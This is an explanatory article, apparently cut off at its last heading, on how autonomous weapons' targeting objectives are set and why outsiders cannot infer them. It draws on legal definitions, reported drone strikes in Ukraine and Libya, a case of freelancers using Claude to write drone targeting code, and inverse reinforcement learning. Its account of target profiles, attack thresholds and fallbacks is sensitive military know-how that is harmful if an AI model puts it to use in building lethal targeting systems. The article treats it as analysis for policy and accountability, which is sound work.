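# Unknown programmed objectives of military robots and the risk that they kill innocent people

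## What is a military robot's objective, and where is it set?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who launches it does not choose its specific target. It can be a drone, a missile, a gun turret or a boat, and it need not contain any artificial intelligence. Its sensors register heat, shape, movement or radio signals, its software compares the readings with a stored description of a target (the target profile), and a match triggers the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, uses this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Some old weapons meet it, including ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles and, in a crude way, landmines.

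Official definitions mostly agree on that core but differ in the details. The US Defense Department's directive uses almost the same words as the ICRC. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts who have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems under a United Nations convention, adds a verb by requiring that the system "identify, select, and engage" a target. The international lawyer Aurel Sari excludes mines, because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing it with anything. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reviews a decade of such drafting disputes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. No treaty settles the definition. The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according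 to a United Nations transcript, but a November conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes how the Predators and Reapers that the United States flew over Afghanistan helped find targets, while a person, often on the other side of the world, decided whether to fire.

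A guided missile is not an autonomous weapon if a person has already chosen what it should hit, however good its seeker. A bomb that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target, and a missile that a crew fires at one known radar uses its sensor only to improve its aim. But Sari points out that if the crew widens the launch settings so that the seeker can select any target of a given class within a search area, the missile starts to become an autonomous weapon with no change of hardware.

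Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition too. Project Maven, an American programme, picks out objects in video and satellite images. Habsora, an Israeli system, reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data before it flags a target. Such tools may have a great deal to do with who dies, but they apply no force, and at least one human decision stands between their output and a strike. (That decision can shrink to pressing "confirm".)

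### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the level of human involvement in an attack come from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both with no human input.

Human Rights Watch also counted as "fully autonomous" any weapon with so little supervision that its operator is on the loop in name only. According to one account quoted in the 2012 report, the operator of the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, had about half a second to overrule it. The US directive uses "autonomous weapon system" for weapons under supervision as well as those without it, as Human Rights Watch (2013) explained, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean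 a weapon that somebody is watching. The definition at the head of this page also counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person can veto its actions.

A weapon's place in the scheme can depend on which mode it is set to. In 2010, South Korea installed a sentry gun, the SGR-1, along its border with North Korea for testing. The gun detected people by heat and movement and needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. A person facing the gun cannot see which mode it is in.

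In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and cited predictions that they were 20 to 30 years away. The ICRC now says that weapons with autonomous modes are being used in current conflicts. Armies have mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator able to intervene, but the ICRC sees these practices becoming less strict.

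### The layers of an objective

The loop scheme covers who can stop an attack. To know what the robot will attack, one also needs to know its objective, which is whatever its instructions, settings and training together make it pursue, whether or not anyone intended it. (Lawyers use "military objective" to mean an object that a force may lawfully attack.) In practice, the robot's objective is spread over several layers that different people fill in at different times, so one can't look it up in a single line of code.

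In a hypothetical case, an enemy brigade gets its ammunition by truck at night, along a road through farmland. A commander wants to stop the trucks. An operator has a drone that can circle for two hours, carries an ordinary camera and a heat camera, and destroys a vehicle by diving into it.

The commander wants to keep ammunition from reaching the brigade, but the drone is programmed only to look for trucks. If the brigade withdraws at midnight, the commander no longer has a reason to stop the trucks, but the drone keeps looking for them.

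Whether this is an autonomous weapon depends on how the commander frames the order. An order to attack "military trucks on this road" gives the drone a class of targets, and the drone determines which trucks to attack. If scouts had watched four particular trucks pull into a wood and the operator had sent the drone after those four, people would have determined the targets. The chair of the UN expert group drew the line at about this point in a September 2026 session, according to the UN's automatic transcript. The definition excludes a system sent against a formation that the attackers have themselves identified, but includes one that determines which objects to attack within a class of targets.

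The rules of engagement come next. They are the force's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. In NATO, according to Sari, the alliance's governing council approves the kinds of target that planners may consider, commanders keep a list of things nobody may strike, and reviewers check each planned target against the law and the rules of engagement. Just before the attack, somebody must obtain "positive identification", which means reasonable certainty that the thing in view is a valid target. Suppose the rules for the road permit attacks on military vehicles and forbid any strike within 300 metres of the village. Unlike the 300-metre limit, "reasonable certainty" is not easy to turn into a setting.

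Then the operator sets the area and time of the attack, in this case six kilometres of road from one to three in the morning, when a curfew keeps civilians at home. The ICRC treats limits on area and duration as essential, because circumstances are more likely to change between launch and strike when either is larger. If the authorities lift the curfew that night to evacuate the village, the limits the operator set don't change.

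The target profile has to describe a "military truck" by features a camera can measure, perhaps three axles, a high cargo bed with a canvas cover and a hot engine. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, centred its analysis on this step. Its *Target profiles* (2020) proposed the profile as a building block for defining these weapons and as the place to attach rules. The step deserves this attention because the profile describes only physical features, and whether a truck is military can depend on who is using it.

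A tank is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in an hour. Other objects qualify only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. A careful profile may distinguish purpose-built army trucks carrying shells from farm vehicles, but if the enemy has requisitioned farm vehicles to carry the shells, a profile that matches those will also match the ones farmers still use. The ICRC's longer paper warns that a weapon meant for soldiers' utility trucks could strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

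A classifier, which is software trained on examples, applies the profile by sorting what the sensor detects into classes and giving each result a confidence score. For the road drone, a contractor would have collected and labelled thousands of pictures of vehicles, then trained the software until it sorted them well. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it may rest on features that merely tend to go with military trucks, such as paint or canvas. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, recognises its target by the hostile radar signal, which is also what puts the object in the target category. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, has to rely on learned stand-ins for the legally relevant features, so its reliability depends on how well the stand-ins correspond to those features.

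The attack threshold is the score above which the drone dives. With a threshold of 0.90, it attacks a vehicle that scores 0.93 and leaves alone one that scores 0.85. At 0.70, the drone would miss fewer army trucks but hit more tractors. No lawyer can say what the figure should be. According to Sari's survey of military manuals, Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Someone still has to choose a number, and a classifier's score is not necessarily a probability.

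Finally, fallbacks determine whether the drone carries on or flies home if jamming cuts the link, and whether it lands, destroys itself, or settles for another target if two hours pass without a truck. The Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar goes silent. Rafael, which makes the SPICE-250, has left it to the buyer's policy and rules of engagement whether the bomb may hit another object when it cannot find its assigned one, and has talked of adding automatic selection of a secondary target. This layer is easy to overlook, and it can replace all the others. If the road drone's fallback is "any vehicle", its objective changes for the last ten minutes of its flight.

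Who fills in which layer varies between armies and between products. For the road drone, a plausible division of labour looks like this:

| Layer | Who sets it | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The commander | The commander's staff, and the operator in outline |
| Rules of engagement | The government and senior command | The force itself; the public and the enemy see little |
| Area and time | The commander and the operator, for each mission | Both of them, and nobody on the road |
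| Target profile | The manufacturer and military engineers; the operator picks from a menu | Its makers in detail; the operator sees a label such as "truck, military" |
| Classifier and training data | The manufacturer and its suppliers | The manufacturer has the data; the learned rule is hard for anyone to read |
| Attack threshold | The manufacturer by default, or the force | Whoever has access to the settings, which may not include the operator |
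| Fallbacks | The manufacturer by default, or the force, or the operator | As for the threshold |

All of these decisions are about categories, and people make them before launch. The machine then handles individual cases by searching the road, scoring each vehicle, ranking the candidates if there are several, and confirming the strike. This division is less clear if the software keeps adjusting its profile or threshold after people have approved them.

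### Who counts as innocent

"Innocent" here has a legal meaning more than a moral one. A conscript is a lawful target even if he has never fired a shot. The law protects civilians, even those who cheer for the war, except while they take a direct part in the hostilities. It also protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

Both categories depend on things a camera detects poorly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief loses protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if the aim is to sell the weapons for private gain. A lawful target can also become protected within seconds, as when a driver jumps from the first burning truck and raises both hands. To a sensor, those hands may look much like those of a man shouldering a rifle.

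Distinction, the most basic of the three duties that protect these people, allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. So the truck has to qualify when the drone hits it, regardless of whether it qualified at launch.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether an army truck may be attacked can therefore change when a bus pulls up beside it, or if its brigade already has all the shells it needs, and the target profile includes neither fact.

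Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to keep civilians from harm: checking the target, choosing weapons and tactics that limit the harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. The ICRC infers that the law may require an attacker to use a different weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm.

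The ICRC and Sari disagree about when a target must be checked. The ICRC holds that when users activate the weapon, they must judge every strike it might carry out, which is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and time. Sari replies that the duty is to verify the actual object, here a truck that nobody had seen when the drone took off, so the operator cannot fully meet the duty at launch and part of the checking falls to the machine. If Sari is right, the classifier and the threshold help carry out a legal duty, and an engineer who chose 0.90 because it looked good in testing has helped determine how that duty is met.

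### Two ways of not knowing

The fear that such a robot will kill innocent people is based on real events, such as a strike at Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine. Two separate problems underlie this fear.

Outsiders cannot know the objective. A farmer who hears the drone cannot tell whether it is looking for trucks, whether his own truck would score 0.40 or 0.95, or whether the drone's permitted two hours have already ended. The enemy and any later investigator are in much the same position. Some governments want to keep the inner layers secret. At the September session, Türkiye stated for the United Nations record that nothing in the experts' report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

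The drone's owners may also be wrong about its objective. The commander believes that it attacks military trucks. The operator knows that the menu option was labelled "truck, military". The contractor knows that it attacks anything that looks enough like a certain set of pictures, but has never seen this road. Each of them may be right about one layer of the objective while the drone does something that none of them would have approved. The ICRC regards using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict as tantamount to firing blind. A commander can be in that position without realising it, because each layer looked sensible to the person who set it.

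## What is known about the autonomous weapons that have already killed?

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Molniyas, small mass-produced aircraft that look like model aeroplanes, and one was heading for a petrol station. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who had taken shelter below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) named the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

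Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no person had chosen the drone's final target. The people who launched the drone had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its onboard software selected the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The words "most likely" suggest that Kramer's sources inferred the target from the drone's training and had no record of what the software selected on that flight.

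Human operators chose the city, the petrol station and the kind of object to attack, and left only the choice among objects to the drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has tested such drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres. Nobody outside Russia seems to know why it chose those targets.

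The choice of target didn't kill anyone. The drone crashed before it reached a tank, so this was not a case of software mistaking a person for a target. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, puts the deaths down to a miscalculated flight path. An older drone on its way to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. A pilot watching through the camera might have steered round the building, or might have crashed too. So the strike is good evidence that an autonomous weapon has killed civilians, and much weaker evidence that they died because it was autonomous. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have blown up fuel at a petrol station in a city. (Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.)

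Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killed civilians. Both armies already used AI for the "last mile", where a pilot picks the target and software keeps the drone on it.

### How investigators learned what the drones were trained to attack

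Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the Ukrainian argument that no human picked the target. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the half-dozen aircraft in the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage of such drones.

Radio silence alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because some older drones communicate with the pilot through a fibre-optic cable and others fly to preset coordinates. Bondar called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but a computer of that sort can do many jobs. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, which it described as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. The same module has turned up in other Russian weapons, including, according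 to Ukrainian military intelligence, a new cruise missile.

The contents of the module are much better evidence. Ukrainian officials said they could open its memory because it was not encrypted. They found images of the terrain, which let the drone navigate by landmarks, and code that showed which types of object the developers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The images alone would fit a drone that only flies to a fixed point, but the code let investigators read part of the weapon's target profile directly instead of guessing it from where the drone went.

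The public has only the officials' word for what the code contains. Nearly everyone who vouches for the account is Ukrainian: air defence commanders, the forensic team, and Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute. Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, as Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* noted, so there is no Russian account to compare with Ukraine's.

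The physical evidence is also incomplete. Officials showed the Times reporters debris from two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia modules inside. Meduza noted that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Officials say they examined a module from the 6 July attack, but Kramer's phrase, "the Nvidia chip in the Zaporizhzhia attack", leaves some doubt about which of the six aircraft it came from. The argument about the fatal drone therefore relies partly on its resemblance to the others. That is reasonable for aircraft of one model in one group, but drones that look identical can have different settings.

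Even the Ukrainian witnesses describe the drone differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, says "machines are making decisions to strike". Kushnikov calls the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions fit an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but Kushnikov's is more useful because it directs attention to whoever programmed it.

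Together, this evidence makes a strong case that Russia has flown Molniyas that select their own targets, and a fairly good case that the drone of 6 July was one of them. We can only guess what its software was aiming at when it hit the wall.

### Who could have known, and when

Before launch, the Russian team that prepared the drone knew which petrol station it would fly to and which objects its software could recognise, but they did not know which tank it would select and presumably did not foresee the wall.

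According to Meduza, Ukrainian specialists had already found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, and Ukraine dates the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. So the specialists could have known that drones of this type were flying over the city. It is unclear whether they had also read a list of targets by then. An adviser to President Zelensky had written on social media that Russia was testing self-targeting systems, but that warning was too general to give residents a reason to avoid petrol stations in particular.

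During the flight, air defence crews could detect that the group was not transmitting. They could infer from this that nobody was steering by radio, but not what the drones would attack. Without a link, the Russian team could neither see what the camera saw nor call the drone back. People on the ground could perhaps see or hear it coming, but they could not tell whether its target was them, the building or the fuel. Knowing that the drone was trained on propane tanks would have given them only limited protection, because they would have kept away from the tanks and the drone exploded before it reached the tanks.

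Outsiders learned part of the objective only afterwards, and by luck, because some of the drones failed to detonate and whoever built them had left the modules unencrypted. The public found out on 24 August. If the builders encrypt the next batch, investigators will have only a wrecked aircraft, a camera and a common computer. They could probably still argue from these that the drone flew without a pilot, but they could not read what it was meant to hit.

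### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine had apparently used a weapon with a much broader objective two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that in 2024 a Ukrainian force sent ten quadcopters to the front in what Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, called "Terminator mode". He described the test to a journalist at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, and his account appeared in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut.

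The drones were to attack whatever they detected in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. There was no video feed or other link to the drones, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, and the company has not repeated the trial.

This objective is easier to state than the one in Zaporizhzhia, but "everything" can't be quite literal. The software must have treated some shapes as targets and ignored trees and rubble, and Kokhanovskyy has not said publicly how it distinguished them. Nothing in his description would exempt a wounded soldier, a medic or a villager who had refused to leave. If the description is accurate, their protection depended entirely on where and when somebody launched the drones.

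The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the American coverage, reports that drones with human pilots flew over the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that the Ukrainians concluded the autonomous drones had killed them. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds that the test destroyed a truck.

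There is no video from the attacking drones, so nobody watched the soldiers die. Chasiv Yar was on an active front, where soldiers die from many causes, so two bodies are weak evidence that the drones killed anyone unless somebody had surveyed the ground just before the launch. The main witness also makes drones for a living, and "everything will be dead" is partly a sales pitch. But the claim is modest in scale, and after Zaporizhzhia it is plausible that drones would attack whatever they recognise in an area.

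Castellanos-Jankiewicz presents the deaths of at least two combatants as fact, while Small Wars Journal adds "if confirmed". The more cautious reading seems better, since the claim rests on a single disclosure two years after the event. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the coverage said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions, which is compatible with a one-off experiment elsewhere. Practical problems may partly explain why the experiment was not repeated. InternetUA's summary mentions the careful planning such an attack needs, the danger to one's own troops and to civilians, and the lack of any comparison with what human pilots would have hit.

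### The tests in Crimea

Ukraine has since gone further, though less is public about it. In an interview with Kramer (2026) for *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described a drone that selects its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

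Fedorov was in a position to know, and his statement is an admission by the side that did the testing. No such admission exists for the Russian drones. But Fedorov also wants robots to do the fighting wherever possible, and he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to a private company. There is nothing in Kramer's interview about what the drone was set to attack, so the danger to civilians is hard to judge.

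Gizmodo writes that the Crimean tests caused no civilian casualties. Meduza more carefully writes that nobody has reported any deaths from them. The difference matters in occupied territory, where independent investigators can't easily visit the site of a strike. The tests are therefore a known use of autonomous weapons, but they aren't yet known to have killed anyone.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Five years before New Scientist's "first time" report, newspapers around the world reported that a drone in Libya might have hunted down soldiers on its own. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that, if confirmed, the attack would probably be the first known case of a weapon based on machine learning being used to kill.

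The source was a March 2021 report by a panel of experts that monitored the Libyan conflict for the United Nations Security Council. One passage describes an offensive near Tripoli, begun in March 2020, in which forces allied with the internationally recognised government pushed back those of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, and by other munitions that circle before they strike. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the paragraph.

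Because of the "or", the sentence would be true even if only unmanned combat aircraft, which usually have remote pilots, had attacked and no Kargu-2 had attacked anybody by itself. In the next sentence the panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes what the drones could do without a link, but it does not establish that they had no link that day or that nobody was steering them.

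Whether anyone died is just as uncertain. Axios thought the experts implied that someone had, but Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) observed that they did not say so for certain. The news stories rested on two paragraphs of a 548-page report, according to TechYes' *Killer robot autonomous drone attack libya un report context*. The United Nations declined to comment to The New York Times, according to the copy of the article in News Sniffer's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*.

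Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions remnants of one Kargu-2, though it was not clear who had launched it. The manufacturer, STM, has described this model as using machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. Neither the wreckage nor STM's description shows how someone had set this particular drone. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia also lacked that information until they opened the module.

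The passage says only that the drones attacked "targets". It does not say whether the software searched for trucks, weapons or human figures, or how it would have responded to a soldier who threw down his rifle. On the published evidence, an autonomous attack in Libya is possible, but that it killed anyone is a further inference. The case is still worth knowing, mainly because people so often cite it as settled.

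### Freelancers with a chatbot

In all these cases, outsiders arrived only after the weapon had flown, if at all. But in one recent case Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, saw an objective while its developers were still writing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six groups or individuals in China, Russia and Yemen who used Claude for work connected with conventional weapons, against the company's rules.

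A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of attack drones whose onboard software could select targets and order detonation with no human in the loop. The target classes included "person". The software sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian equipment on the friendly list. Anthropic's summary mentions no third class for civilians. If there was none, the software would have had to classify a civilian as "enemy" or "friendly", or fail to recognise them.

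The team began in mid-May 2026 and did both civilian and military jobs. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. The team's members appeared to have ties to a regional university and claimed to have funding from the Russian Defence Ministry and two state technology programmes. Anthropic could not verify these claims and concluded that the team was not a state entity, which The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) also stressed.

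This case helps show who sets the inner layers of an objective. A few contractors decided what counted as an enemy, and a commercial AI model wrote and tested much of the code. The manufacturer was not a large arms company with a testing department and lawyers who review its weapons. If an army had bought the software, the people who knew it best would have been freelancers, who might already have moved on to other work.

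That kind of outsourcing has become easier. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in an interview that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving the software of a drone or missile (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Internazionale, 2026).

The case rests on Anthropic's reading of its own customers' conversations, which nobody else can check. Anthropic found that the team had tested its software on real electronic boards, but did not report that a drone had flown with the software or killed anyone. It also did not connect the team with the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia.

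Anthropic banned the accounts. It notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered such work from recovered hardware and public sources. A company that hosts the model can see the target classes months before there is any hardware to recover, but only while the developers use its service. One of the Chinese developers in the same threat report was already running a second model on an internal network alongside Claude.

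## Why can an outside observer not tell what a robot will attack?

Few outsiders can watch developers write a weapon's target classes, as Anthropic did. Most encounter a finished weapon, and different outsiders need to know different things about it.

To decide where to go, a civilian under a drone needs to know whether it attacks people, which objects to keep away from, and how long the danger will last. She can hear the engine, perhaps recognise the model, and remember what similar drones hit last week. She can infer something about the drone's range and warhead from its shape, but nothing about its target profile.

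An enemy soldier who wants to surrender remains a lawful target until he makes that clear. He needs to know whether the weapon will stop attacking if he raises his hands, whether anyone is watching through its camera, and what to do next, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same from a trench.

An investigator who arrives afterwards has more time and perhaps some wreckage. The damage shows what the weapon hit, but not what it was set to attack, what its camera registered in the last seconds, or who chose the settings. In Zaporizhzhia, code from the wreckage revealed part of this. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly through jamming without a link, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. This is slightly overstated, because a drone that fails to explode may keep its memory, but one that works as intended usually destroys the evidence.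 If the strike was a mistake, it will also be hard to tell whether the cause was a malfunction or enemy tampering, according to *Military and killer robots*, a page by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty against these weapons.

### Where the ignorance comes from

Part of the problem is ordinary military secrecy. A force knows which target classes it has loaded into its robots but chooses not to publish them. Encryption keeps them secret even if the enemy captures the hardware.

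An operator can also change a drone's settings between flights, such as by switching from "armoured vehicles" to "all vehicles" or lowering the attack threshold, without altering anything visible on the aircraft. Even if investigators recover all the settings from a wrecked drone, they therefore have only limited evidence of what another drone will attack the next day.

If a robot chooses targets with a learned classifier, there may be no secret document that states its rule, because nobody has put the rule into words. An investigator who obtains the software can feed it photographs and record the scores, but cannot be certain from those scores how it would treat a new photograph.

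Older weapons were easier to understand. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes defensive systems with fixed and fairly simple target profiles, such as projectiles in the sky, and notes that their operators are more likely to understand what might trigger them. This simplicity also helps outsiders. A fishing crew that knows a warship's gun fires only at fast objects in the air has little reason to fear it.

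### Why watching does not settle it

A patient observer might hope to work out the objective from the drone's behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows when this can succeed:

$$P(\text{objective} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{objective}) \times P(\text{objective})$$

After an observer sees a robot's behaviour, the probability that the robot has a given objective is proportional to the probability of that behaviour under the objective, times the prior, which is the probability the observer gave the objective beforehand. If the behaviour is equally probable under every candidate objective, seeing it does not change the observer's probabilities.

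Suppose a drone is circling a street, and a resident thinks it could be looking for fuel tanks, military vehicles or any person at all. Based on earlier attacks on the city, she gives these probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. (All the numbers are invented.) Suppose also that the drone would circle with probability 0.8 whichever of these it was looking for. Multiplying her probabilities by 0.8 gives 0.40, 0.32 and 0.08, and rescaling these to add up to one gives 50, 40 and 10 per cent again, so seeing the drone circle doesn't help her tell what it will attack.

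The drone then dives. If it dives at a fuel tank with nobody nearby, and that dive has a probability of 0.5 under the fuel objective and 0.01 under each of the others, the resident's probability for the fuel objective rises to 98 per cent. But a dive at an army truck with the driver standing beside it might have a probability of 0.5 if the drone attacks military vehicles, 0.5 if it attacks people, and 0.01 if it attacks fuel tanks.

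| Objective | Before | After circling | After a dive at a lone fuel tank | After a dive at a truck and its driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel tanks | 50% | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| Military vehicles | 40% | 40% | 2% | 78% |
| Any person | 10% | 10% | under 1% | 20% |

The dive at the truck nearly rules out fuel tanks as the robot's objective, but it is still four times as likely to be targeting military vehicles as people. So even an attack may not reveal the objective, and by then it is too late to protect anyone beside the target.

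The resident can also learn from a drone that does not attack. If it has ignored people walking about in full view for ten minutes, the "any person" objective is less likely. If a drone with that objective would hold off for so long only one time in five, and a drone with either of the other two would always ignore people, the probability of the "any person" objective falls from 10 per cent to about 2. But the resident has to guess the one-in-five figure. The permitted area might begin at the next corner, or the permitted time at one o'clock. If she thinks such settings would make a drone with the "any person" objective hold off nine times out of ten, the probability falls only to 9 per cent.

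Machine learning researchers have studied a more general form of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the software learns a policy, a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions typically fit the same behaviour, even if the observer knows the whole policy and can assume that it is optimal.

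The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a simple case, in which the agent always takes the same action, $a_1$. A list of rewards $R$, one for each situation, fits this behaviour if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ are tables of the probabilities that each action leads from one situation to another, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The part from the second bracket onwards is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation if it carries on as before. So the condition means that no other action would lead to a higher expected future reward. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any behaviour. A less trivial example is that "a point for each fuel tank" and "a point for each fuel tank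 or person" predict the same flight over a petrol station with nobody at it.

To pick one reward function, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the observed action clearly better than the next best one and keep the rewards small and mostly zero. These rules of thumb are sensible, but they reflect the analyst's preferences and add no evidence about the agent.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that if an agent's choices contain a known kind of randomness, watching it pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about what that reward is. For a drone, that would mean showing it streets with only tanks, only trucks and only pedestrians. The owner can do this on a test range, but a resident can't, and she also can't be sure that the objective stayed the same from one flight to the next.

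All of this assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and may do so badly. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, an agent that pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are at least as simple as the sensible one.

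The theorem assumes an observer who already knows the entire policy and can predict every action. That would be enough for a resident, who only needs to know where the drone will dive. The theorem matters more to an investigator, because the drone's objective bears on whether anyone committed a crime. A drone that kills a man beside a fuel tank could be an accurate weapon against people or an inaccurate weapon against fuel tanks. To choose between these explanations, the investigator has to assume something about how well the weapon works, or find out from test data and code.

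### Keeping clear and judging the enemy's intentions

A family driving through the street would be safer leaving the car if the drone attacks vehicles, and staying in it if the drone attacks people on foot. Because the safest action under one objective is the most dangerous under the other, general advice to "be careful" is of little use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a mathematical result for the extreme case in which any reward function is possible. Whatever someone does, their loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

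A commander may not be able to tell whether a drone loitering near a border radar is there to photograph it, to attack it if it switches on, or to attack it in five minutes regardless. That uncertainty gives the commander a reason to assume the worst and fire first. Stop Killer Robots warns that fast and unpredictable weapons could make conflicts spiral out of control. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that accidents and miscalculations will drive such a spiral if states agree on no common limits. Both are forecasts. Such escalation is plausible, but it depends on how much officers on each side already know about the other's weapons.

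### Surrendering to a machine

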